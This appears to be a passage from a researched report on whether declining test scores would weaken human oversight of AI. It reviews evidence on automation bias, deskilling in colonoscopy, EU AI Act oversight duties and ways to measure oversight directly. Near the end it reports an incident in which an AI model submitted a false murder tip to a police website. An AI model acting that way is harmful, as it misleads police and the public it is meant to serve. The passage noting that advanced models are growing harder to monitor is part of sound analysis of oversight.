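The largest body of evidence on whether high scorers do better work comes from research on hiring. Psychologists measure a test's validity, the correlation between people's scores and their job performance. For more than 20 years, the standard figure for cognitive ability tests was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reduced it to 0.31.

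Most of that reduction depends on one disputed statistical correction. An employer who hires only high scorers gets staff with similar scores, so the scores can't explain much of the difference in how well they work. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards to estimate what it would be among all applicants. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), a follow-up by Sackett and colleagues, argues that earlier reviews adjusted too much. About 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job, and their employers had almost never used the test to hire them, so their scores should have varied nearly as much as applicants' scores.

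Newer data give an even lower figure. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* combines 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and reports a correlation of 0.16 between test scores and job performance, or 0.22 after corrections. One proposed reason is that employers now count teamwork and helpfulness as part of good performance, and these depend less on reasoning ability.

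Other psychologists reject the lower estimates. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, point out that current employees' scores can span a narrow range even if nobody tested them at hiring, because weak performers leave and strong ones get promoted. They say the data behind most of the 2022 estimate show this narrowing directly. With what they consider the right correction, validity ranges from 0.39 in unskilled jobs to 0.74 in professional and managerial ones. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the revised ranking of selection methods "flawed and misleading".

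*It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* rightly objects that merging simple and complex jobs hides how the validity of cognitive tests differs between them. Ones and Viswesvaran report uncorrected validities of 0.13 for unskilled jobs and 0.32 for professional and managerial ones. Most oversight of AI is complex work, so test scores probably predict performance in it better than they do in the average job.

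For premise 6, though, the dispute matters less than it does to employers. A 3-point fall in IQ is 0.2 standard deviations. Multiplying that by the validity gives the expected fall in average performance:

| Estimate | Validity | Expected fall in performance (SD) | Share performing below the old average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 54% |
| Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 52% |
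| *A Contemporary Look* | 0.22 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Ones and Viswesvaran, professional and managerial jobs | 0.74 | 0.15 | 56% |

Before the fall, 50% would have performed below the old average, so even the highest estimate implies only a modest change. The lower estimates may understate the effect, because people in the same job differ less in IQ than the whole population does. If their scores vary two-thirds as much, 3 points is 0.3 of their standard deviation, and the smallest fall in the table becomes 0.07. On the other hand, the calculation treats a gap between generations like a gap between two colleagues, so it assumes that the whole fall is a loss of ability, which premise 3 could not establish.

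Oversight also differs from the average job in ways that could make ability matter either less or more. Sackett and colleagues expect ability to matter most for what people can do at their best, for example when a soldier repairs a radio while an examiner watches, and less for what they do day after day, when effort counts too. Reviewing AI decisions is mostly everyday work. But ability has long been a strong predictor of how well people learn, and anyone who oversees AI has to keep learning about new systems.

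Employers who want good overseers have better tools than an IQ test. On the 2022 figures, structured interviews have a validity of 0.42 and job knowledge tests 0.40. When Sackett and colleagues removed cognitive ability from a set of six selection measures, the set's validity dropped only from 0.61 to 0.56. Ones and Viswesvaran reply that people acquire job knowledge partly through cognitive ability, so a knowledge test partly measures cognitive ability too.

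### Reasoning ability and wrong answers from AI

A more direct way to test premise 6 is to give people faulty AI advice and see whether high scorers catch more of it. Shaw and Nave did this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). Their participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set up to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random and with equal confidence.

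In the first experiment, 359 people attempted puzzles in a laboratory. Those without the chatbot got 46% right. Those with access to it got 71% right when its answer was correct and 32% when its answer was wrong. People with access were also more confident than those without it, by 12 percentage points, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Participants also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence. Among those who consulted the chatbot, the odds of following a wrong answer fell by about three-quarters for each additional standard deviation of fluid intelligence. This large effect is the best evidence for premise 6.

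However, the design favours intelligence. The puzzles need no subject knowledge and take much the same ability as the intelligence test, so a good reasoner could work out the answer and see that the chatbot was wrong. An auditor who checks a medical or legal system also needs to know medicine or law.

Even with this advantage, a 3-point fall would make little difference, raising the share of wrong answers that people follow from about 80% to 84%, based on the first experiment's figures. Trust in AI mattered nearly as much as intelligence, with each additional standard deviation multiplying the odds of following a wrong answer by about 3.5.

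The second experiment, with 485 people, found no relationship between fluid intelligence and following the chatbot. But that analysis appears to combine the chatbot's right and wrong answers. A good reasoner should accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones, so the two tendencies could have cancelled out. Across all the studies combined, people with lower fluid intelligence did follow the chatbot more uncritically.

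Working conditions had larger effects. In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, which had 450 participants, some earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. The table shows how often people who consulted the chatbot followed its advice.

| Condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Difference (points) |
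|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 93% | 80% | 13 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80% | 75% | 6 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 67% | 72% | −5 |
| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 88% | 80% | 8 |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 92% | 58% | 34 |

The last column shows how well people distinguished good advice from bad. The change under time pressure could be due to chance, but the improvement with payment and feedback could not. Payment and feedback raised the odds of rejecting a wrong answer about fourfold, roughly as much as one standard deviation of fluid intelligence did in the first experiment. A standard deviation is equivalent to 15 IQ points, five times a 3-point fall.

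Feedback can also mislead people. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which participants discussed science, logic and probability questions with an AI assistant. In one experiment, the assistant ended by arguing against an answer that the participant had got right and felt sure about. Among participants who had received feedback on earlier questions, 21% gave in if the assistant had always been wrong until then, and 67% gave in if it had always been right. Without feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

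People need feedback to learn that an assistant is unreliable, but a good track record makes them easier to mislead when the assistant errs. The participants who best resisted being misled scored high on need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking. This is a disposition rather than an ability, and the conscript tests did not measure it.

An overseer who is unsure whether the AI is right should say so and ask someone else. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) finds that people are less willing to admit they don't know when they have AI advice, even if the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

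### The oversight paradox

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (July 2026) does not mention population test scores, but it explains how oversight could weaken. People keep the skill to check an AI system by doing the work themselves, and the AI system now does that work for them. The article gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them. The lawyer may eventually lose the ability to sense what a contract has left out. People hand more work to better AI systems, so oversight could weaken as AI improves.

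AI models are also improving quickly, according to the article. Human experts score about 65% on a set of doctoral-level science questions. The best AI model scored 39% in late 2023 and about 94% in 2026. Population test scores have moved by a few points a decade, so they account for almost none of the change in the gap between overseers and AI.

Results can improve even when oversight weakens. Suppose an AI system gets 10 cases in 100 wrong and its reviewers catch half of the errors, so five get through. A better system gets one case in 100 wrong, and its reviewers, now complacent, catch only a fifth of its errors, so an average of 0.8 per 100 cases get through. The paradox is most serious where the remaining errors are much more harmful than the old ones. The article also claims that many overseers today could no longer do the work without AI, but it gives no figures.

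Its argument combines two mechanisms that need separate evidence. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately, and it can affect people whose skills are intact. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task.

### Automation bias in pilots and doctors

Training and selection do not prevent automation bias. The World Economic Forum cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots overlooked problems the automation had missed or followed its faulty prompts. They made errors in around 55% of these cases, although the information they needed was available to check.

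The clearest medical example in Sánchez's review is an experiment with 27 radiologists who rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
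| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, and experience helped only when the machine was wrong. An employer who watched these radiologists work with a reliable system could not have told which of them could catch its errors. The experiment exaggerates the problem, because 12 of the 40 test suggestions were wrong, a far higher share than in clinical use, and no patient depended on the result.

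The absence of a warning can also mislead people. In another study in the review, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI failed to flag, they detected 39% when using it and 71% when working unaided.

Expertise seems to protect people from automation bias mainly when they are doing their own job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The four without it all tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Five of the studies that found bias used online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Those workers earn more by finishing quickly, so they had little reason to check the advice. Such laboratory results may therefore overstate how often professionals follow bad advice.

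The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Although the corrections were simple, participants made fewer of them when each one took extra work. Participants with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions. An employer could reduce the extra work by redesigning the screen.

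Teaching people about AI doesn't guarantee better oversight either. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received deliberately faulty suggestions still reasoned worse than those who received unaltered ones. The course may have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

### What happened to endoscopists' skills

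The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined only colonoscopies that doctors did without this software, in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it.

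The study covered 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced endoscopists. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of unaided procedures before the software arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for this fall of 6.0 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

If the software caused the fall, these doctors lost about a fifth of their unaided detection rate within months. Their general intelligence could hardly have changed that fast, so IQ tests given before and after would not have shown the loss.

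But the study was observational, so the software may not have caused the fall. The doctors did not choose their patients or the timing at random, and the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* reports the researchers' own cautious conclusion that continuous exposure "might reduce" unaided detection.

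A later and larger trial found no deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

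| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The small changes among experienced doctors are consistent with chance. Three of them found more growths at the end than at the start, and three found fewer.

The two studies may differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using the software. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors, who found no more growths with the software than without it, never relied on it enough to lose any skill.

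The software helped inexperienced doctors while it was on. Their unadjusted detection rate was higher after the software was removed than at the start, but some of them did very few procedures in the last phase. After adjusting for differences between the doctors, the two rates were about the same. These doctors had not lost skill, but using the software had not taught them any. A profession in which beginners always work with AI could end up with few people who can check it, even if no individual gets worse.

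A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues is more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues report that doctors' unaided detection did not decline in it, and that doctors who were already good at detection learned faster. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a letter about the study, calls it a reassuring signal. But doctors also improve with experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill from using the software.

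### Critical thinking among AI users

Evidence from office work relies more on self-reports. In a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, *The impact of generative AI on critical thinking*, knowledge workers reported putting in less cognitive effort when they used AI. We would expect a useful tool to reduce effort, and this may be harmless for routine tasks. To learn whether oversight suffered, researchers would have to plant errors in the AI's work and count how many the workers caught.

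*Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) combines a survey with seven reasoning questions. People with lower scores were more likely to agree that AI had reduced their patience to struggle with problems. The correlation was moderate, and the direction of causation is unclear. AI use might weaken reasoning, or people who find reasoning hard might be quicker to leave it to AI. The second explanation would give some support to premise 6, because lower-scoring people would rely on AI more and get less practice.

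### Gains from people and AI working together

The studies of bias and deskilling mostly measure what happens when the AI is wrong or absent. When the AI works, patients often benefit. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast screening trial of 105,934 women, in which doctors supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. The scan-reading workload fell by 44%. The rate of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which is used to gauge how many were missed, was no worse.

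In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, detection software raised the share of procedures in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. This gain of 14.4 percentage points is more than twice the Polish loss. As long as the software is always on, most patients are better off even if the doctors' unaided skills decline.

The gain is a good reason to use the software, but it only shows how well doctors and software perform together. Whether people can still oversee the software depends on what doctors add when it fails, and that contribution can shrink even while the team's score rises.

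### How oversight skill and test scores can diverge

Ability matters as well as practice. Ones and Viswesvaran cite research showing that deliberate practice often explains surprisingly little of the difference in expert performance, while cognitive ability helps people acquire expertise. A less able generation might therefore need longer to become good overseers or to recover lost skills. But new software can remove practice from a job within months, while average test scores take decades to move by a few points.

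Oversight skill could fall while IQ scores rise. American adults gained 1.2 points a decade on the Wechsler test. Even if test scores had a correlation of 0.74 with job performance, that gain would improve performance by only 0.06 standard deviations a decade. If American professionals stopped doing the work they now review, their performance could easily fall by more than that.

Oversight could also improve while national test scores fall. Suppose a Danish agency's new reviewers have an average IQ 2 points lower than their predecessors'. They could well catch more errors than their predecessors did if the agency has them decide some cases unaided, tells them promptly when they miss an error and gives them enough time per case.

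## How institutions change the picture, and what to measure instead

An agency that organises its reviewers' work well may perform just as well after their average test score drops by 2 points. Premise 7, the last in the oversight argument, is that institutions do not make up for lost ability in this way. Comparing whole countries is one way to check this premise, because how well a country has been governed already reflects whatever its institutions add or waste.

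### National test averages and the quality of government

Countries with higher average test scores tend to have better-rated governments. Jones and Potrafke, in *Human Capital and National Institutional Quality*, found that test averages strongly predict a country's score on an index of property rights. *Quality of Institutions* reports that, across 113 countries in 2006, average IQ has a positive effect on the efficiency of government, regulation, the rule of law, political stability and citizens' voice. If these relationships were causal, a fall in scores would make government worse, and institutions would not make up for it.

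Much of the data behind such findings is poor. Jones and Potrafke used two sets of national averages, one of them from Tatu Vanhanen and Richard Lynn, the psychologist who argued that differences in fertility lower scores. In a 2006 book, Lynn and Vanhanen gave IQ estimates for 113 countries and filled in 79 more, partly by averaging neighbouring countries' figures. Their sources used different tests in different years, and it is often unclear whether the samples were nationally representative. When Wicherts, Dolan and a colleague added African studies that Lynn and Vanhanen had left out, the average for sub-Saharan Africa rose from 67 to 82. That 15-point change, which came from the choice of studies, is several times the declines that worry the forum essayist. In 2020 the European Human Behavior and Evolution Association called any conclusions drawn from these data "unsound".

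Jones and Potrafke's other data set is better, because Rindermann and colleagues based it on international school tests such as PISA. The psychologist Earl Hunt also argued that test averages correlate with measures of well-being even among developed countries, where the scores are more reliable. But governments run schools, so good government may produce high scores rather than result from them. The psychologists Martin Brunner and Romain Martin think that what national averages have in common reflects a country's prosperity, not general cognitive ability.

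Even if the whole relationship between national average scores and quality of government were causal, a 3-point fall in a country's average would have only a small effect. If national averages have a standard deviation of 10 points and their correlation with quality of government is 0.6, the fall would lower the country's quality of government by 0.18 standard deviations (0.6 × 3 ÷ 10).

### The ecological fallacy

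The main problem is that a relationship between groups can differ from the relationship between the individuals in them, even when the data are perfect. Researchers call inferring one from the other the ecological fallacy.

Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) gave the classic demonstration, using the 1930 US census. Among people aged 10 and over, 9.9% of those born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the United States. Across individuals, foreign birth and illiteracy therefore had a small positive correlation of 0.118. Across the 48 states, however, the share of people born abroad and the share who were illiterate had a correlation of −0.526. States with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy, presumably because immigrants had settled where the native-born population was better schooled.

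Robinson also worked out how the two kinds of correlation are related:

correlation between groups = [r − w × √(1 − a²) × √(1 − b²)] ÷ (a × b)

Here r is the correlation among all individuals, w is the average correlation within groups, and a and b show how strongly each characteristic clusters by group. Suppose r is 0.10 and a and b are both 0.3, so differences between groups account for 9% of the variation in each characteristic. If w is 0.05, the correlation between groups is 0.61. If w is 0.15, it is −0.41. The same weak correlation among individuals can therefore occur with a much stronger positive or negative correlation between groups. *Bats, bugs, and babies* gives an invented example of 16 people in four groups, in which two variables correlate at 0.998 between group averages and −0.072 among individuals.

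A correlation between countries' average test scores and the quality of their governments does not show that officials with higher scores govern better. Wealth could produce the correlation by paying for both good schools and a well-staffed civil service. The studies also compare different countries, not one country over time. If Denmark's average fell by 2 points, it would keep its courts, laws and ministries, so it would not become like a country that has always scored 2 points lower.

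The forum essayist makes the opposite inference, from the literacy of citizens to the competence of institutions. Loney and Nagelkerke (2014), in *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables*, point out that some characteristics exist only at the level of a society, such as whether it is a democracy. The legal power to suspend a faulty benefits system is another such characteristic. Caseworkers' ability does not create that power, and the power does not shrink when their successors score lower. Experiments on individuals, such as those with the faulty chatbot, can't show how much of a society's oversight depends on such powers.

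Loney and Nagelkerke think comparisons between groups can still reveal causes when something outside people's control changes what a group is exposed to, and affects the outcome only through that exposure. Norway's school reform, which raised young men's scores, comes close to meeting these conditions. Researchers could check whether local government improved sooner in the areas that lengthened schooling first. The result would still be open to doubt, because extra schooling might improve government other than by raising scores, for instance by teaching people what they can demand from officials.

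### Whether oversight improved while scores rose

We can also check the generous assumptions above against history. They imply that the 29-point rise in scores over the past century improved the quality of government by 1.7 standard deviations, enough to lift an average country into the top 5%, and that oversight of other technologies also improved greatly.

Oversight did improve in some fields as test scores rose. Flying is far safer than it was in the 1950s, and drug companies now have to show that a medicine works before they sell it. But it is hard to give test scores the credit, because wealth, years of schooling and the number of trained engineers all rose over the same century. Oversight also tended to improve in steps. In 1962, the US Congress began to require proof that drugs work, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries.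 Airliners got flight recorders, which help accident investigators regardless of their ability.

There is also no consistent record of how good oversight was. The number of known failures rises when a technology becomes more dangerous, but also when inspectors look harder. Technologies became more complicated as well, so overseers could have improved and still fallen behind. Even if we could prove that oversight had not improved, the reason could be that ability matters little, or that the relevant abilities hardly rose, since many of the past gains were specific to particular kinds of test question.

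### How institutions compensate or fail

An institution can more than offset a modest loss of ability by adding a second reviewer. Suppose a reviewer checks matches from a face-recognition system and rejects 60% of the false ones. If two reviewers have to confirm each match independently, a false match gets through only when both miss it, so the pair stops 84% (1 − 0.4²). If a fall in ability cut each reviewer's rate to 58%, the pair would still stop 82%, compared with 60% for a single reviewer before the fall. The gain disappears if both reviewers miss the same matches, for example because the second trusts the first.

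The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires this check for some high-risk uses. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a page in its online guide to the Act, nobody may act on a match from certain remote biometric identification systems until two competent people have verified it separately. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work, where it would often matter most.

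The Act also contains broader duties that deal with training, checking tools, information and authority:

| Duty | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Providers and users of AI systems must support their staff's AI literacy | Since February 2025; weaker since 27 July 2026 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them | From 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
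| Duties of organisations that use high-risk systems (Article 26) | They must assign competent overseers, keep logs and suspend risky systems | Same dates as Article 14 |

The duties described in the European Commission's *Article 26* would give a benefits agency much of what its caseworkers cannot supply themselves. The agency would have to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. It would also have to keep the AI system's logs for at least six months, so somebody could check them for a pattern of wrongly rejected claims. If the agency had reason to think the system presented a risk, it would have to stop using the system and tell the provider and the regulator.

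The two most important duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days before the deadline, according to the law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. One reason was that the technical standards showing companies how to comply were late. *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems.

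Lawmakers also softened the AI literacy duty. Organisations originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they only have to take measures to support AI literacy, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The lawmakers explain that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small firms. Those reasons would apply equally if the workforce's test scores were rising.

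Organisations can also comply only on paper. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies required to document who oversees a system tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. *Article 14* requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the focus on providers neglects how design and context cause the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the agency using the system decides how many cases a reviewer has to clear in an hour.

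The World Economic Forum article on the oversight paradox makes a similar distinction between formal and effective oversight. A law can give someone the power to intervene without ensuring that they can tell when to use it. The article recommends that the rules require a demonstrated ability to override the system, not just a reviewer's presence. It also notes that the EU's AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the companies it regulates.

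Premise 7 is therefore uncertain. Institutions can make up for a loss of a few IQ points, but they don't always do so, and the EU has delayed its main measures for doing so until at least December 2027.

### Whether capacity keeps up with demand

Oversight can become inadequate even if nobody's ability falls, because AI systems may do more work that needs checking. Suppose an agency's reviewers can carefully check 500 decisions a day. If its AI system goes from making 500 decisions a day to making 5,000, the reviewers can check only one in ten. No plausible rise in their average IQ would make up for a tenfold increase in their work.

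AI systems are quickly becoming able to do more work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its own Claude Fable 5.2. Two other leading models in Anthropic's results scored about 21%, roughly eight times the best score in October 2025.

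Over the same 13 months, a decline at the Norwegian rate would lower average IQ by about 0.4 points, and one at the Danish rate by about 0.1. These figures are not directly comparable with the index, which measures what AI can do, not how much checking it needs. Better systems may make fewer errors, and people can use AI to help check AI. But someone has to either review each project an AI agent completes or take it on trust, so the demand for oversight could multiply within a few years while test scores barely change.

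*Gradual disempowerment* gives several reasons why society's capacity to oversee AI may not keep up. Companies may develop AI faster than regulators can adapt, and AI systems may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow closely. Companies that keep strict human oversight may lose business to competitors that do not. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced AI models are becoming harder to monitor.

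### Measuring oversight directly

Researchers could find out whether oversight is weakening without using population test scores. The most direct method is for an agency to plant known errors among the AI decisions that reviewers ordinarily check and count how many they catch. The agency would repeat this each year with errors of the same difficulty. Airport security services similarly insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners check.

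The detection rate would reflect the reviewers' alertness, their judgement and their willingness to overrule the machine. If the agency also gave them a reasoning test, it could see how much reasoning ability matters in the job. Researchers have planted errors in experiments, such as the one with 27 radiologists, but a single experiment cannot show a trend. An agency would need to plant about 750 errors a year, or roughly two a week for each of eight reviewers, for a fall in the detection rate from 60% to 55% to exceed the usual margin of error.

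The rate could be too high if the planted errors are more obvious than real ones, or if they are more frequent, which would make reviewers unusually alert. AI systems also change, so the typical errors of 2026 may be rare by 2030. Keeping the old errors in the test makes results comparable across years but makes the test less relevant, as with the Norwegian army's old vocabulary questions.

Organisations could detect deskilling by having professionals who normally use AI do some cases without it. The colonoscopy studies in Poland and Norway did this, and their method would suit other kinds of work. The World Economic Forum article notes that pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot, and recommends similar practice for office workers who use AI.

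How well people perform unaided depends on which cases they get. The Polish study had this weakness, which assigning cases at random would avoid. Working unaided is a different task from checking a machine's work, so a lawyer might become slow at drafting contracts but still notice a missing clause. Regular testing also gives people practice, so those who take part may keep skills that their colleagues lose.

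The time from an incident to its discovery shows how well a whole organisation notices problems, including through its logs and complaint channels. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip did no harm because it was marked as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. Fortune and The Business Times covered the case in October, and the police called the delay "unacceptable". The two months combine the time Anthropic took to notice the tip with the time it took to tell the police, and a useful record would list them separately.

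Average discovery times can get worse when oversight improves, because the average leaves out incidents that nobody discovers. Suppose a company finds ten incidents, each one week after it happened. It then searches its old logs and finds ten more, each nine weeks old. Its average discovery time rises from one week to five, although it has now found twice as many incidents. Planted errors avoid this problem because the organisation knows how many there are to find.

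*Article 26* will require organisations to report serious incidents immediately, which could provide some of these data from December 2027. But the duty begins when an organisation identifies the incident, so the reports will show how long discovery took only if they also record when the incident happened.

The European Commission's *Article 70* already requires every EU member state to give its AI authorities enough staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and other relevant subjects. Every two years, starting in August 2025, each government must also report to the Commission on the authorities' money and staff and assess whether they are adequate. The first reports make a weak baseline because, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, most member states were behind schedule in naming their authorities a week before that deadline.

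Governments also have an incentive to describe their own funding as adequate. A staff count can't show how skilled the staff are or what companies let them see, and ten experts with access to a model's logs may learn more than fifty who rely on the company's summary. So regulators could also publish how many leading models outside evaluators examined before release, how long they had, and what information the companies withheld. Staff numbers also need to be compared with workload. If a regulator doubles its technical staff while the number of AI systems it supervises grows tenfold, it has 80% fewer staff per system.
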